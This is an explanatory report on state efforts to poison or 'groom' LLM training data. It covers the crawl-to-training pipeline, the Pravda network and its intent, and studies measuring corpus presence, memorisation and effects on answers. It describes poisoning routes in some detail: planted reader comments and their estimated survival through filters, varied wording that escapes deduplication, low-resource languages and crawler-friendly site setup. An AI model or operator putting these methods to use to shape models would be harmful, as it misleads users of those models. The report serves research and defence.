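# Does foreign-interference law cover manipulating the training data of AI systems?

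## How web text reaches AI models, and what the law means by foreign interference

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text, most of it from the public web. Anyone who publishes on the web can therefore try to shape what the models learn, and some states and their contractors appear to be doing so. It is unclear whether foreign-interference law forbids this. Diplomats and legislators wrote the existing rules with other conduct in mind, such as bribery, broadcasts, break-ins and undeclared election spending. Applying those rules to a model's training data (the text it learns from before release, also called a corpus) requires some knowledge of how text gets there, because the route determines whom the state deceived, whether it broke into anything, and what anyone can prove afterwards.

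### From a web page to a model

Suppose a little-known news site posts an article in English in the spring of 2024. First, a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds, has to collect it. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a small nonprofit publishes in regular releases. The archive leaves out many pages. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) quotes its main crawl engineer, who calls the common belief that it contains the entire web "absolutely not true".

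The site's owner can make its pages more likely to be collected. A file called robots.txt lists the parts of a site that crawlers may visit (crawlers can ignore it), and a sitemap gives them a directory of links. The way a page is built also affects what crawlers collect. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit of Common Crawl by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), looked for the sites of Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms that redistributes state media under other names. The archived pages that the lab checked contained no article text, because the sites load their articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's bot does not run.

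Most large companies keep the next steps secret. The Allen Institute for AI, an American research nonprofit, publishes them, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) give figures for each stage in *Olmo 3*. They started with 104 Common Crawl releases, up to the end of 2024, which held 252.6 billion documents. A first round of filters cut these to 38.8 billion by removing spam and adult sites, pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, and everything not in English.

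The next step was deduplication. Exact copies made up 67% of what remained. A further pass removed near-copies, such as one article on several domains with different headers, and kept only the most recent version. After a final pass for repeated passages, 9.7 billion documents were left. Deduplication hinders anyone trying to flood a corpus, because a thousand copies of one article count as one. Some developers are less strict. The makers of FineWeb, a family of open corpora, removed duplicates within each crawl but not across crawls. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found 118 million state media articles in FineWeb, but only 58 million after discounting repeats.

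If our article has survived, it now gets a quality score. Ettinger and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise documents that resemble good examples, mostly chat transcripts and plain-language explanations. Such a score doesn't measure truth, so a clear but false article can do well. They also sorted the documents into 24 topics and decided how much of each to include, a step known as mixing. Their mix strongly favoured science and software, which presumably reduced the share of politics. Within a topic, they dropped the worst pages and repeated the best, up to seven times in one illustration.

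The final mix contained 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of those crawled. Many of the documents left out were duplicates. About one in three of the 9.7 billion that remained after deduplication were included.

Some developers add more political filters, so one company may keep an article that another removes. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), on a multilingual European model, describes special filtering of Russian-language data to keep out state propaganda. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a classifier for "policy-prohibited" content, which its developers applied to Common Crawl data up to October 2025.

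Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next one. After each error, the training process adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The model does not store the article as a file, and usually only a faint trace of it remains. But the model may retain a text that recurs often nearly word for word, which researchers call memorisation, and can then continue that text from its opening sentence.

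In a shorter stage called midtraining, Olmo 3 was then trained on 100 billion selected tokens. Of these, 22.5% came from higher-quality Common Crawl pages, and smaller shares came from question-and-answer sets based on Reddit and Wikipedia. Later fine-tuning, on example answers and on judgements about which answers are better, turns the raw model into a chatbot. It can also hide what the model learned earlier, so DFRLab ran its memorisation tests on a raw model. The whole process is slow enough that our article from the spring of 2024 would have reached users of Olmo 3 in late 2025.

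### Retrieval leaves the model unchanged

A page can also reach a user more directly, through retrieval. Many chatbots search the web when someone asks a question and give the model both the question and the pages they find. The page affects that one answer but does not change the model's weights.

A company can stop retrieving from a bad domain as soon as it discovers the problem, but DFRLab holds that the only fix for text already in the weights is a full and very expensive retraining. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) write more cautiously that recent work suggests developers cannot easily remove such influences without damaging the model.

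Retrieval and training also call for different evidence. When a chatbot cites a propaganda site, the citation is evidence of retrieval but doesn't show what the model learned in training. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) counted the sources that four AI search assistants cited in 18,263 answers about Latvia's parliamentary election, and concluded that the citation pattern came mainly from how the assistants retrieve. Even specialists blur the distinction, since the study's title uses "grooming", a term that most people associate with training.

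### Poisoning, grooming and ordinary propaganda

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. It does not have to involve politics or a state. A criminal who plants a hidden trigger phrase in code repositories is also poisoning data.

LLM grooming is a narrower idea. The American Sunlight Project, a Washington group that studies disinformation, uses the term for mass-publishing propaganda so that AI systems will absorb and repeat it. The group's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) applied the term to the Pravda network, a large set of automated pro-Kremlin sites. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) classify grooming as a form of data poisoning. They also report that the company NewsGuard uses the term more loosely, to include getting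 pages into the search engines that chatbots consult. Grooming in this looser sense need not involve training data, so it is worth checking which meaning an accusation relies on.

Propaganda written for people also ends up in training corpora. Waight and colleagues compared the Chinese-language part of an open corpus with texts that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found long shared passages in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. They say the mechanism is similar to data poisoning but does not require intent, and they believe the influence so far has been unintentional.

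These practices differ in whether they target human readers or machines, whether the state publishes under its own name or hides behind someone else's, and whether the publisher meant to change a model or did so unintentionally. A single article can be aimed at both readers and crawlers, and the text may look the same whichever audience it is meant for.

A bad answer also doesn't show which practice produced it. Alyukov and colleagues point to data voids, subjects on which so little reliable text exists that poor sources dominate what a chatbot finds. This can happen without any manipulation. But GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) warns that adversaries can create such gaps as well as exploit them.

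### Influence, interference and intervention

States constantly try to influence one another, and most of this influence is lawful, such as when an ambassador gives interviews or a public broadcaster runs a foreign service. Interference is influence by illegitimate means, typically covert, deceptive, corrupt or threatening ones. Each national statute sets its own legal definition of interference.

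Prohibited intervention, a term of international law, is much narrower than interference. It means one state coercing another in matters the other is entitled to decide freely, such as its choice of government. Secretly planting lies in a corpus could well be interference without being intervention, because deceiving people is not obviously the same as coercing their state.

The EU uses its own policy term, foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). The fourth threat report of the EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service (EEAS, 2026), defines it as a "mostly non-illegal" pattern of conduct that harms, or could harm, a society's values, procedures and politics. The conduct must be manipulative, intentional and coordinated. Both state and non-state actors can engage in it, directly or through proxies.

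This definition describes FIMI as "mostly non-illegal", so calling something FIMI does not identify a broken rule. It also includes non-state actors, so the label does not establish that a state is responsible. The definition fits LLM grooming fairly well, and EEAS lists grooming among the ways operators use AI. It fits a state broadcaster that publishes under its own name less well, unless something about the conduct is manipulative.

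### Four kinds of rule

Binding international law consists of treaties and custom, which is the practice that states accept as law. It mainly binds states. A state is responsible for a contractor's conduct only if the law attributes that conduct to it, and the victim's government must seek any remedy from the responsible state's government.

States have also agreed on voluntary norms, including the UN norms for responsible behaviour in cyberspace. A state that ignores one may be criticised but is not legally liable for breaching the norm itself.

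National law applies to people and companies. It includes foreign-interference and computer-crime offences, election law and AI regulation, and EU law serves a similar function for the member states. Prosecutors need a suspect within their reach, and they often have none when the operators are in the state that pays them. Some of these laws also apply to the model's developer, even though someone else did the manipulating.

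Private rules are the terms that platforms, hosting companies and online encyclopedias impose on their users. They bind only by agreement, but they can be enforced quickly and without proof that a state was involved. For example, InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian contractor, planned a Wikipedia-style site about Armenian politics. At least three such sites went up, and the hosting provider blocked them.

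### Four model cases

In the intrusion case, a state breaks into a developer's or data supplier's systems and alters training data. For example, its hackers might enter the servers of a firm that sells news archives to AI companies and rewrite a few thousand articles before delivery. This example is invented, while the other three cases have at least partial counterparts in the record. Sherman (2025) notes in *Securing data in the AI supply chain* that access controls and encryption, the usual defences for stored data, do not adequately deal with poisoning. One reason is that an attacker who can get a text crawled doesn't need to break in.

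In the insertion case, a state covertly plants text on other people's sites, for instance when officials pose as volunteers and rewrite Wikipedia's account of a border dispute. Wikipedia is an attractive target because developers may use it more than once in training. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, added it to their corpus as a separate source and used it again in midtraining. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) used data from CheckFirst, a research company, on Wikipedia articles that linked to Pravda sites. The links show that outside material can enter Wikipedia this way, but not who placed it there, and an ordinary editor may have mistaken the sites for news.

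In the covert-publishing case, a state secretly runs its own websites and floods the open web with text for crawlers to collect. According to InternetUA's summary, the Social Design Agency's leaked plans included a German project of about 200,000 web pages meant to promote chosen narratives in search results and AI systems. The state deceives people about who is speaking, but it does not hack anything or misuse another person's site.

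Open state media don't involve even that deception. Acknowledged or state-controlled media publish in bulk, and crawlers collect their pages like those of any other site. In January 2023 the Russian state broadcaster RT ran an article with false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. DFRLab found that Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year.

Li and colleagues counted 8.26 million English-language pages from Russian state media in FineWeb, along with 15.7 million from American outlets and 6.35 million from British ones. A rule against all state media in training data would therefore cover the BBC as well as RT. State media made up well under 1% of the English pages in each crawl but 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur, a language with little other training text.

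This case may matter more in practice than the secret ones. In the Latvian study, the covert Pravda network supplied only 1% of the citations to hostile-state sources, and open Russian state media and institutions supplied most of the rest. The state source also becomes harder to see as other sites copy the text. Only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state texts came from a known government or news domain, so a developer who blocks the official sites will miss most of the copies.

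### The order of questions

Someone judging a real incident has six questions to answer, and the order saves work:

1. What did the operators do, and did they hide it?
2. Did the text reach a model, through a training corpus or through retrieval?
3. Did it change the model's answers?
4. Who did it, and does a state answer for them in law?
5. Which rule applies to that conduct by that actor?
6. What response does the rule, or the absence of one, leave open?

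Action is sometimes still possible when the answer to the second or third question is "no", because some offences cover attempts and a platform can close a fake account without showing that any model learned from it. An unanswered fourth question is a more serious obstacle, because most of international law then has no state to apply to. This happens often; the EEAS could not attribute 65% of the 540 incidents it recorded in 2025.

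## Documenting the operation: who has planted text for AI systems, and how intent is shown

Most of the public evidence about planting text for AI systems comes from one case, the Pravda network. Several teams have examined it and largely agree that its operators copy Russian propaganda onto sites that look like independent local news. Their motive is harder to establish. Those who accuse the operators of grooming assume that they meant to reach AI systems, but nobody has published a document in which the operators say so.

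### How the Pravda network works

VIGINUM, the French agency that detects foreign digital interference, exposed the network in February 2024. Its report *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes 193 sites in three groups. The largest group had 147 sites, whose addresses named Russian and Ukrainian places. The earliest dated from March 2013, and many ran fairly harmless local news. In 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, the operators added 41 sites for Russian speakers in Ukrainian towns such as Kherson and Mariupol. In June 2023 they added five more, with "pravda", the Russian for "truth", in their addresses. These were written for Western readers, in French, German, Polish, Spanish and English.

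The sites publish nothing original. Software copies posts from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, and translates them where needed. Nobody seems to check the output. One French article called the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, "the Column". The five newest sites published 152,464 articles in less than three months. The French one listed a source under each article, so it hid who ran the site more than where the text came from.

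In a second part of the report, VIGINUM traced the network to TigerWeb, a web design company in Russian-occupied Crimea. Old versions of some sites carried the company's logo and an email address belonging to its head, Yevgeny Shevchenko. VIGINUM suspected that TigerWeb was working for somebody else but could not identify the client.

The Pravda network kept growing after it was exposed. *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024), from the European fact-checking network EDMO, reports a significant expansion within weeks. By early 2025 the American Sunlight Project had counted 97 sites, with new ones for countries in Africa, Asia and the Middle East, for languages such as Basque, and for subjects such as NATO and Emmanuel Macron. A site about Syria appeared shortly after the Assad government fell. Most sites also gained an English version, and the same English article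 often appeared on many of them.

### Where the figure of 3.6 million articles comes from

NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) states that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, and that these "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems". The figure is an estimate from the American Sunlight Project, not a count of articles published in 2024. In January and February 2025, its researchers picked ten sites at random, found that they published an average of 213.4 articles per site in 48 hours, and scaled this up to the whole network and a full year.

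Ten sites is a small sample for a network whose sites vary so much in output. The Serbian-language site supplied 1,112 of the 2,134 articles, and without it the same method gives about 2 million articles a year. The sample also missed the site about the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours and would add more than 600,000 a year. The American Sunlight Project therefore thinks its estimate is too low, although it announced a more cautious "at least 3 million".

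So the network probably does publish millions of pages a year, but many are copies of one another, and publishing a page does not put it in a model's training data. DFRLab found that, by November 2025, Common Crawl had archived only about 40,000 pieces of the network's English-language content.

### Were machines the intended audience?

In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project concluded from outward signs that the network's most likely intended audience was automated. It also considered two other motives, which could coexist with grooming. The operators might want to saturate the web so that people and secondary sources come across the material more often, or they might want people to see a claim in several places, since repetition makes it easier to believe. In April 2026 DFRLab, also relying on outward signs, went further and wrote that the network is "almost certainly intended" to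 shape the answers of certain models.

The most striking sign is that few people read the sites. The one about the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. Half of the network's Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. Lavoipierre and Workman (2025) report in *Pro-Russian influence operation targeting Australia in lead-up to election* that an Australian government taskforce found "very low" traffic to the local Pravda site and fewer than ten subscribers to its Telegram channel.

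NewsGuard also gives 955 as the number of monthly visitors to a different site, pravda-en.com, so one of the two figures may be a mistake. By then, pravda-en.com was an old address that redirected visitors to a newer one. Readership had also been higher in November 2023, when the five Western sites averaged about 31,000 visits each, according to VIGINUM.

The small readership may also mean only that the operation failed. An analyst at the security company Recorded Future, whom Lavoipierre and Workman interviewed, called the Australian site "low-level, insignificant activity". NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi replied, in effect, that failure doesn't explain why the operators never tried to win an audience. Sadeghi's argument is better, but somebody did try to win the sites an audience at least once. From October 2023, VIGINUM observed 304 automated accounts on X sharing links to six Pravda articles.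 The accounts belonged to Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, and it is unclear whether TigerWeb was involved.

Like the readership, the design of the sites suggests that they were built for crawlers rather than people. The American Sunlight Project found no search function, overlapping pictures and home pages that sometimes would not scroll, whereas RT's site is easy to use. The sites are much easier for crawlers to use, and DFRLab attributes the network's presence in Common Crawl partly to how its operators set up the robots.txt file and the sitemap.

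But Google uses crawlers too, and a company that wanted only to raise a site's search ranking would build much the same sitemap. TigerWeb sells search promotion and advertises "elevating sites to the top of Google or Yandex" on its website. VIGINUM found that the French site did not rank highly for general searches such as "France Ukraine", but came first for an unusual search about a Palestinian leader. The poor layout could be the result of low-cost work.

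The operators of the Pravda sites were also mass-producing automated news sites long before ChatGPT was released. The American Sunlight Project dates the Pravda sites to February 2023, three months after that release, and treats the timing as evidence. But VIGINUM recorded 25 site registrations on a single day in December 2013, less than three minutes apart, and another 30 within a few minutes in 2018.

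The volume of articles is weaker evidence of intent than it looks, because deduplication removes most copies. Someone who understood this would vary the wording, and the Pravda operators mostly don't. The American Sunlight Project concedes, however, that outsiders don't know which developers remove duplicates. Translation is more useful for influencing training data, because a Basque version is not a copy of the English one and makes up a larger share of the text in its language. But machine translation costs almost nothing, and the Basque site didn't appear to carry any news about the Basques. Basque could have been chosen deliberately to influence AI systems, or it could be just another language on a list.

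### What John Mark Dougan said

John Mark Dougan, a former deputy sheriff from Florida who fled to Russia in 2016 and became a propagandist there, has come closest to confessing to such an operation. At a roundtable in Moscow on 27 January 2025, he recommended spreading Russian narratives through many outlets because this "affects future AI", and said, "We can actually change worldwide AI." Lavoipierre and Workman report that he also boasted that his own sites had by then "infected" about 35% of the world's AI.

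Dougan was talking about his own websites, but Lavoipierre and Workman take his statement as confirmation of the theory about the Pravda network, and NewsGuard uses it similarly. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks* connects him with Storm-1516, a different operation whose servers Russian military intelligence reportedly paid for. Neither NewsGuard nor Lavoipierre and Workman offer evidence that he helps run the Pravda sites. The sites republish his stories, but they also republish much other pro-Russian material, including posts by an Australian blogger who said he had never heard of them.

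His words are also less clear than the short quotation suggests. He complained that existing models "have all been trained using Western media sources" and wanted models trained "from the Russian perspective", which could partly be a call for Russia to build its own. He may have taken the 35% from his critics and presented it as an achievement, since NewsGuard had reported in 2024 that leading chatbots repeated stories from Dougan's operation 32% of the time.

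The speech is good evidence of what Dougan wanted for his own sites, and it shows that people in Moscow were openly discussing the idea by January 2025. It reveals little about what TigerWeb or its client intended in 2023.

### The duller explanations

All of this would also fit a network with more ordinary aims. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) describes the reposting and translation as an effort "to reach a wider audience and circumvent sanctions". VIGINUM likewise saw the network as another channel for Russian narratives in countries that had banned RT and Sputnik. A high search ranking would serve that aim, since someone searching for an obscure news item may land on a Pravda page without having heard of the site.

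Money is another possible motive. If a client pays TigerWeb by the site or by the article, the company has an incentive to publish as much as it can and report the totals, whether or not anyone reads the articles. This is conjecture, because the terms of any contract are unknown, but it would explain the volume, the carelessness and the lack of interest in readers without assuming that TigerWeb was targeting AI systems. AI crawlers would then be collecting Pravda pages because they collect almost everything.

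A leaked plan could settle whether the Pravda network was meant to influence AI systems. One exists for another contractor, the Social Design Agency, whose German project named AI systems as a target. For the Pravda network, intent can only be inferred, and the inference seems stronger for its later growth than for its origin. TigerWeb probably started out with search engines and human readers in mind. It is harder to see why anyone would keep adding sites that nobody visits, in dozens of languages, unless machines were part of the plan or somebody was paying by volume.

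Even an operator who wanted to reach chatbots may not have been thinking about training. NewsGuard mainly accuses the network of deliberately infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots, and search optimisation is well suited to that. There is less evidence that the network also intended to alter their training data.

Sceptics have mostly questioned whether the operation works, but an attempt can fail and still be deliberate. Alena Radina, in a commentary for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), asked whether the alarm was a moral panic, after two chatbots had rejected two of the network's false stories. The accusation is still being made, and Mukhina (2026), in *How one invented claim becomes a chatbot’s confident answer in cognitive warfare*, reports it from Ukraine's drone chief, who speaks of millions of fake articles.

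Some rules do not require proof that anyone intended to change an AI model. In February 2024 VIGINUM concluded that the network was "foreign digital interference" because of its technical features, its methods and its apparent purpose of spreading pro-Russian propaganda. The agency did not name AI systems as an audience and did not need to. Investigators are in a far stronger position when they have to prove only that someone concealed a foreign propaganda operation.

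### Links on Wikipedia and in Community Notes

Pravda links on Wikipedia would be an insertion case if Russian operators were adding them themselves. DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst found 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Nearly four in five were on the Russian and Ukrainian editions, and only 133 were on the English one. Editors most often cited crimea-news.com, one of the old local portals.

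DFRLab reads the pattern as strategic, citing biographies that overlap across languages and bursts of activity in certain months. Its data also support a more innocent explanation, that ordinary editors mistook the portals for local news. On Ukrainian Wikipedia, many of the affected articles document Russian military losses and use words such as "invasion", which one would not expect from a Russian agent.

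The Washington Post's *Russia seeds chatbots with lies* (2025) states that the Russian operation got the links into Wikipedia "probably with the help of human contractors", but gives no evidence about who they were. Andreyeva, in *Taming the Machines*, credits VIGINUM with documenting "systematic insertion", but the agency's February 2024 reports describe one edit. In December 2023, a user added two Pravda articles as sources to a French page about a naval operation in the Red Sea, a day after the page was created. VIGINUM did not identify the user.

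The links on X are even weaker evidence. Community Notes are short corrections that users of X attach to misleading posts, and DFRLab analysed 153 that mentioned Pravda sites. Most cited the sites to debunk them, including about 25 that dealt with a false story that Ukraine had secretly paid Hollywood actors such as Ben Stiller and Angelina Jolie. A few notes used Pravda pages to support a claim, so a raw count of links would mostly measure the work of people opposing the network. To prove an insertion case, an investigator would need to connect the accounts that placed the links to the operators, and neither set of findings does this.

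### Glassbridge, Doppelgänger and other states

Google's threat analysts identified Glassbridge, the network of Chinese PR firms, in 2024. The firms combine open and clandestine methods, and also run an ordinary business hosting press releases for paying customers. DFRLab found that Common Crawl could read these press releases but not the articles on the firms' own news pages. One release came from the state broadcaster CGTN and promoted a documentary about the Iraq war, timed to an American summit on democracy in March 2023. Firms building for AI crawlers would hardly have chosen a design that hid their main product, the news articles, from the best-known public crawler. The target was probably human readers, and anything crawlers collected was a by-product.

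Doppelgänger is a Russian campaign that began in 2022. According to Euromaidan Press' *Former Florida cop turned Kremlin operative, spreading Russian propaganda*, it aims to weaken Western support for Ukraine by claiming, for example, that sanctions don't work and that refugees are a burden. Its automated accounts on X promote links to human readers, but Common Crawl still archived nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites, "Reliable Russian News", in 2023. Crawlers collect propaganda regardless of its audience, so a site's presence in an archive isn't evidence of what its owners intended.

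There is little evidence about states other than Russia. The Washington Post reports that China has also been seeding chatbots, "to a lesser extent" than Russia, but describes no specific Chinese operation. Andreyeva, writing in late 2025, knew of no large-scale Iranian or North Korean effort to contaminate models, although both countries use AI to produce propaganda.

None of these investigations describes a Western or allied government covertly planting text for AI systems. But they were searches for Russian and Chinese propaganda, so this is weak evidence that other governments don't do it. Marketing firms now use the technique too, selling "generative engine optimization" (getting a client's name into chatbot answers), and any government could buy the same service.

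The investigations don't report any intrusion at a developer or data supplier to alter training data either. The operators they studied put text on the open web and left it for crawlers to collect.

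## Testing whether planted text entered training data and changed a model

Evidence that an operator published text for crawlers doesn't show that any model learned from it. An investigator can look for the text in a training corpus, check whether a model has memorised it, and measure whether training on it changes a model's answers. A positive result on one of these tests doesn't guarantee a positive result on the next, because developers may filter out a page that sits in a public archive, and a model that can reproduce an article may still describe the article as false in its answers.

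So far, the evidence on the Pravda network covers only a publicly archived corpus. The strongest evidence that state-written text changes models' answers comes from Chinese domestic media, which, as far as anyone knows, was not written for AI systems.

### Is the text in the corpus?

Commercial developers rarely disclose their training data, so researchers search public collections that many developers use. For its April 2026 audit, DFRLab counted pages from the Pravda network's English-language site in Common Crawl. The archive held 37 in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab suggests that the crawler had started to treat the site as more valuable. The site was adding pages much faster than Common Crawl was archiving them, so a growing part of its output was missing from the archive.

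DFRLab acknowledges that an archived page may still never reach a model. *TildeOpen LLM* describes a European model whose developers drew on CulturaX and FineWeb 2, two open corpora built from Common Crawl. They removed domains on official blacklists but still found pro-Russian propaganda. They then sorted the Russian text into 200 topics and dropped those with keywords about geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents. Finding Russian propaganda in CulturaX would therefore not show that TildeOpen had learned from it.

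Text planted on other people's sites has to pass the same filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted reader comment would survive them. They posted nothing on real sites and simulated the comments on pages from a recent Common Crawl release. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

- The page has a comment section: 3.4%.
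- The comment is still there after software has extracted the page's text: 71.9%.
- The page then passes the filters behind Olmo 3: 5.5%.

The product is about 0.13%, or one page in 750. Graf and colleagues point out that this is more than Wikipedia's share of the Olmo 3 corpus, which is 0.067% of documents. The comparison overstates what an attacker could do, because it assumes an attacker who tries every page on the web. The estimate also relies on one developer's filters and ignores protections against automated posting that don't show up in a saved page. Still, it makes the insertion case more plausible than if Wikipedia were the only route. Advertisements are not a usable route, because their content doesn't appear in the text Common Crawl saves.

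### What share of a corpus does a flood of articles reach?

DFRLab calls forty thousand pages "paltry" beside the whole archive, though how small the number is depends on the comparison. According to Common Crawl's *November 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025), that month's release contained 2.29 billion pages, 636 million of them at addresses the crawler had never visited before.

| Comparison | Size | Planted pages | Share |
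|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, November 2025 release | 2.29 billion | 40,000 | 0.0017% |
| New addresses in that release | 636 million | 40,000 | 0.0063% |
| A corpus the size of Olmo 3's, if every page survives | 3.15 billion | 40,000 | 0.0013% |
| The same corpus, if one page in eighty survives | 3.15 billion | 500 | 0.000016% |

The first two rows overstate the share, because DFRLab's count built up over many releases and the table divides it by the size of a single release. The last two rows are hypothetical, because Olmo 3's crawls ended in 2024, when Common Crawl held almost nothing from the English Pravda site. One in eighty is the overall survival rate for Olmo 3, and mass-produced copies would probably survive at a lower rate.

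Even if a single release had captured all 3.6 million articles that the network supposedly publishes in a year, they would make up 0.16% of the release.

The campaign could still do harm despite these figures, because its effect depends more on how much other text covers the same subject than on its share of the whole corpus. Suppose that 100 of the 500 surviving pages repeat one invented story about a small town, and that only 50 other pages in the corpus mention the story. The planted pages then make up two thirds of the pages that mention it. A hundred pages about who owns Crimea would be a tiny fraction of the text on that subject.

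But the count doesn't establish DFRLab's own conclusion either, that such a concentration "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on Russian foreign policy. It doesn't measure how many pages survive filtering, how many are copies, or how much competing text there is.

The same amount of planted text makes up a larger share of the training data in a language with less text. The developers of TildeOpen had 397 billion tokens of English text to train on, 9.8 billion of Latvian and 0.5 billion of Maltese. A thousand planted articles of 500 tokens each would make up about 0.0001% of the English text, 0.005% of the Latvian and 0.1% of the Maltese. To make up for the shortage, the developers also repeated text in the smaller languages up to about two and a half times. This is a sensible way to help Maltese speakers, but it would repeat the planted articles too.

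### How much state media is already there

The October 2026 dataset by Li and colleagues, which covers state media from 136 countries in 114 languages, shows the same effect on real text. State media supplied 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl, but 8.3% of the pages in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian. The shares were 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese, which have far more text from other sources.

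A high share of state media pages doesn't always mean propaganda. Li and colleagues found a 7.7% share in one of the two written forms of Norwegian, all of it from independent public broadcasters. Even in Uyghur, the language with the highest share, only about three fifths of the state media pages came from outlets where a government controls the editorial line.

Among English-language state media pages, controlled outlets published 39% in the 2013 crawls and 93% in the mid-2025 crawls. Their share rose for two reasons, neither of which required a state to plant text. The number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled in 2016, and independent publishers began to block AI crawlers in 2024, while most controlled outlets did not.

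The figures depend on which organisations count as controlled. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 classification to every year, and in 2025 the American agency that runs Voice of America moved from "independent" to "controlled". With the 2022 labels, the share still rises sharply, from 33% to 82%.

Counting by domain also misses copies on other domains. In the first of their six studies, published in *Nature* in May 2026, Waight and colleagues matched the text itself. They collected about 730,000 Chinese articles that the state had scripted for newspapers or distributed through Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They then searched CulturaX for documents that shared many five-word sequences with these articles, and found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents did.

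The match rate varied widely by subject. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, between 3% and 24% matched, with the highest rate for meetings of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Documents about football and the weather were close to the average. So a good deal of what a model learns about Chinese politics from Chinese web text comes, directly or indirectly, from the Publicity Department.

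The often-quoted ratio of 41 to 1 between state text and Wikipedia text needs correcting because it compares copies of state text from anywhere on the web with only pages from Wikipedia's own domain. When Waight and colleagues searched for copies of Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio was 12 to 1.

### Has a model memorised it?

When the corpus is secret, a researcher can give the model the opening of a text and test whether it reproduces the rest. A long and accurate continuation is good evidence that the model was trained on the text, if the model cannot search the web and the wording is hard to guess.

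DFRLab ran this test on Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large raw model from Meta. Given the opening sentence of RT's article about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model reproduced the article almost verbatim. It did the same with the press release about the Iraq war documentary from the Chinese broadcaster CGTN. It also gave the correct phone numbers and web addresses of PR firms linked to Glassbridge. These details were of no political interest, but they had passed through Meta's quality checks.

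Two other attempts failed. The Glassbridge news pages, which Common Crawl had saved as empty shells, produced nothing. The Doppelgänger site "Reliable Russian News" also produced nothing, although Common Crawl had archived thousands of its pages.

This last result is too weak to support DFRLab's claim, made in a heading, that Doppelgänger has made little progress in compromising models. Models mostly memorise text that recurs, as the RT article did in Common Crawl. The corpus could contain thousands of different articles that each appear once or twice, without the model being able to recite any of them. The failed test therefore doesn't show whether Meta filtered the site out or the model didn't retain the wording.

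A more serious limit is that DFRLab could not test most of the Pravda network's articles for memorisation, because the network published them after Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023. DFRLab chose an old model because companies seldom release raw models of that size, and it estimated that this one was about two generations behind the leading systems of April 2026. The widely repeated finding that training data is "already compromised" thus combines an RT article found in a model with Pravda pages that nobody has found in one.

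Finished chatbots can also be tested, though this is harder. *Autocomplete*, from heise online, reports that Stanford researchers extracted large parts of the first Harry Potter book from commercial models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In their second study, Waight and colleagues tested five commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They picked the 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished Chinese state text from the rest of CulturaX, and about as many phrases typical of ordinary Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and counted the phrase as memorised if the model's completion nearly matched the real ending. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as high a share as for the ordinary phrases.

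Because political slogans can be easy to guess, the researchers checked how predictable the state phrases were and estimated that they were less predictable than the ordinary ones. They deliberately chose the most characteristic phrases, so the percentages do not mean that the models had memorised up to 10% of Chinese state media.

The team has since repeated the test on ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The project's companion page *Memorization Evidence* reports higher rates for newer and larger models. Some of the increase may come from changes in method. The researchers told only the new models to continue the text without comment, and allowed them longer answers. They also now accept a match anywhere in the answer, which can only raise the count. Comparing state phrases with ordinary phrases within one model is more reliable than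 comparing old models with new ones.

Even if a model recites a text perfectly, that doesn't show who put the text in its training data. A model can learn the same sentences from a fact-checker who quotes a false article at length as from the article itself. A model that has memorised a claim may also have learned that the claim is false.

### Does training on it change the answers?

Only an experiment can show that a text caused a change. In their third study, Waight and colleagues started with Llama 2 13b, a fairly small model trained on very little Chinese. They trained separate versions of it further, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news articles that the state had scripted, other articles from state-controlled media on similar topics, or a random sample of other Chinese web text. They then trained every version to answer questions, using the same English-language data.

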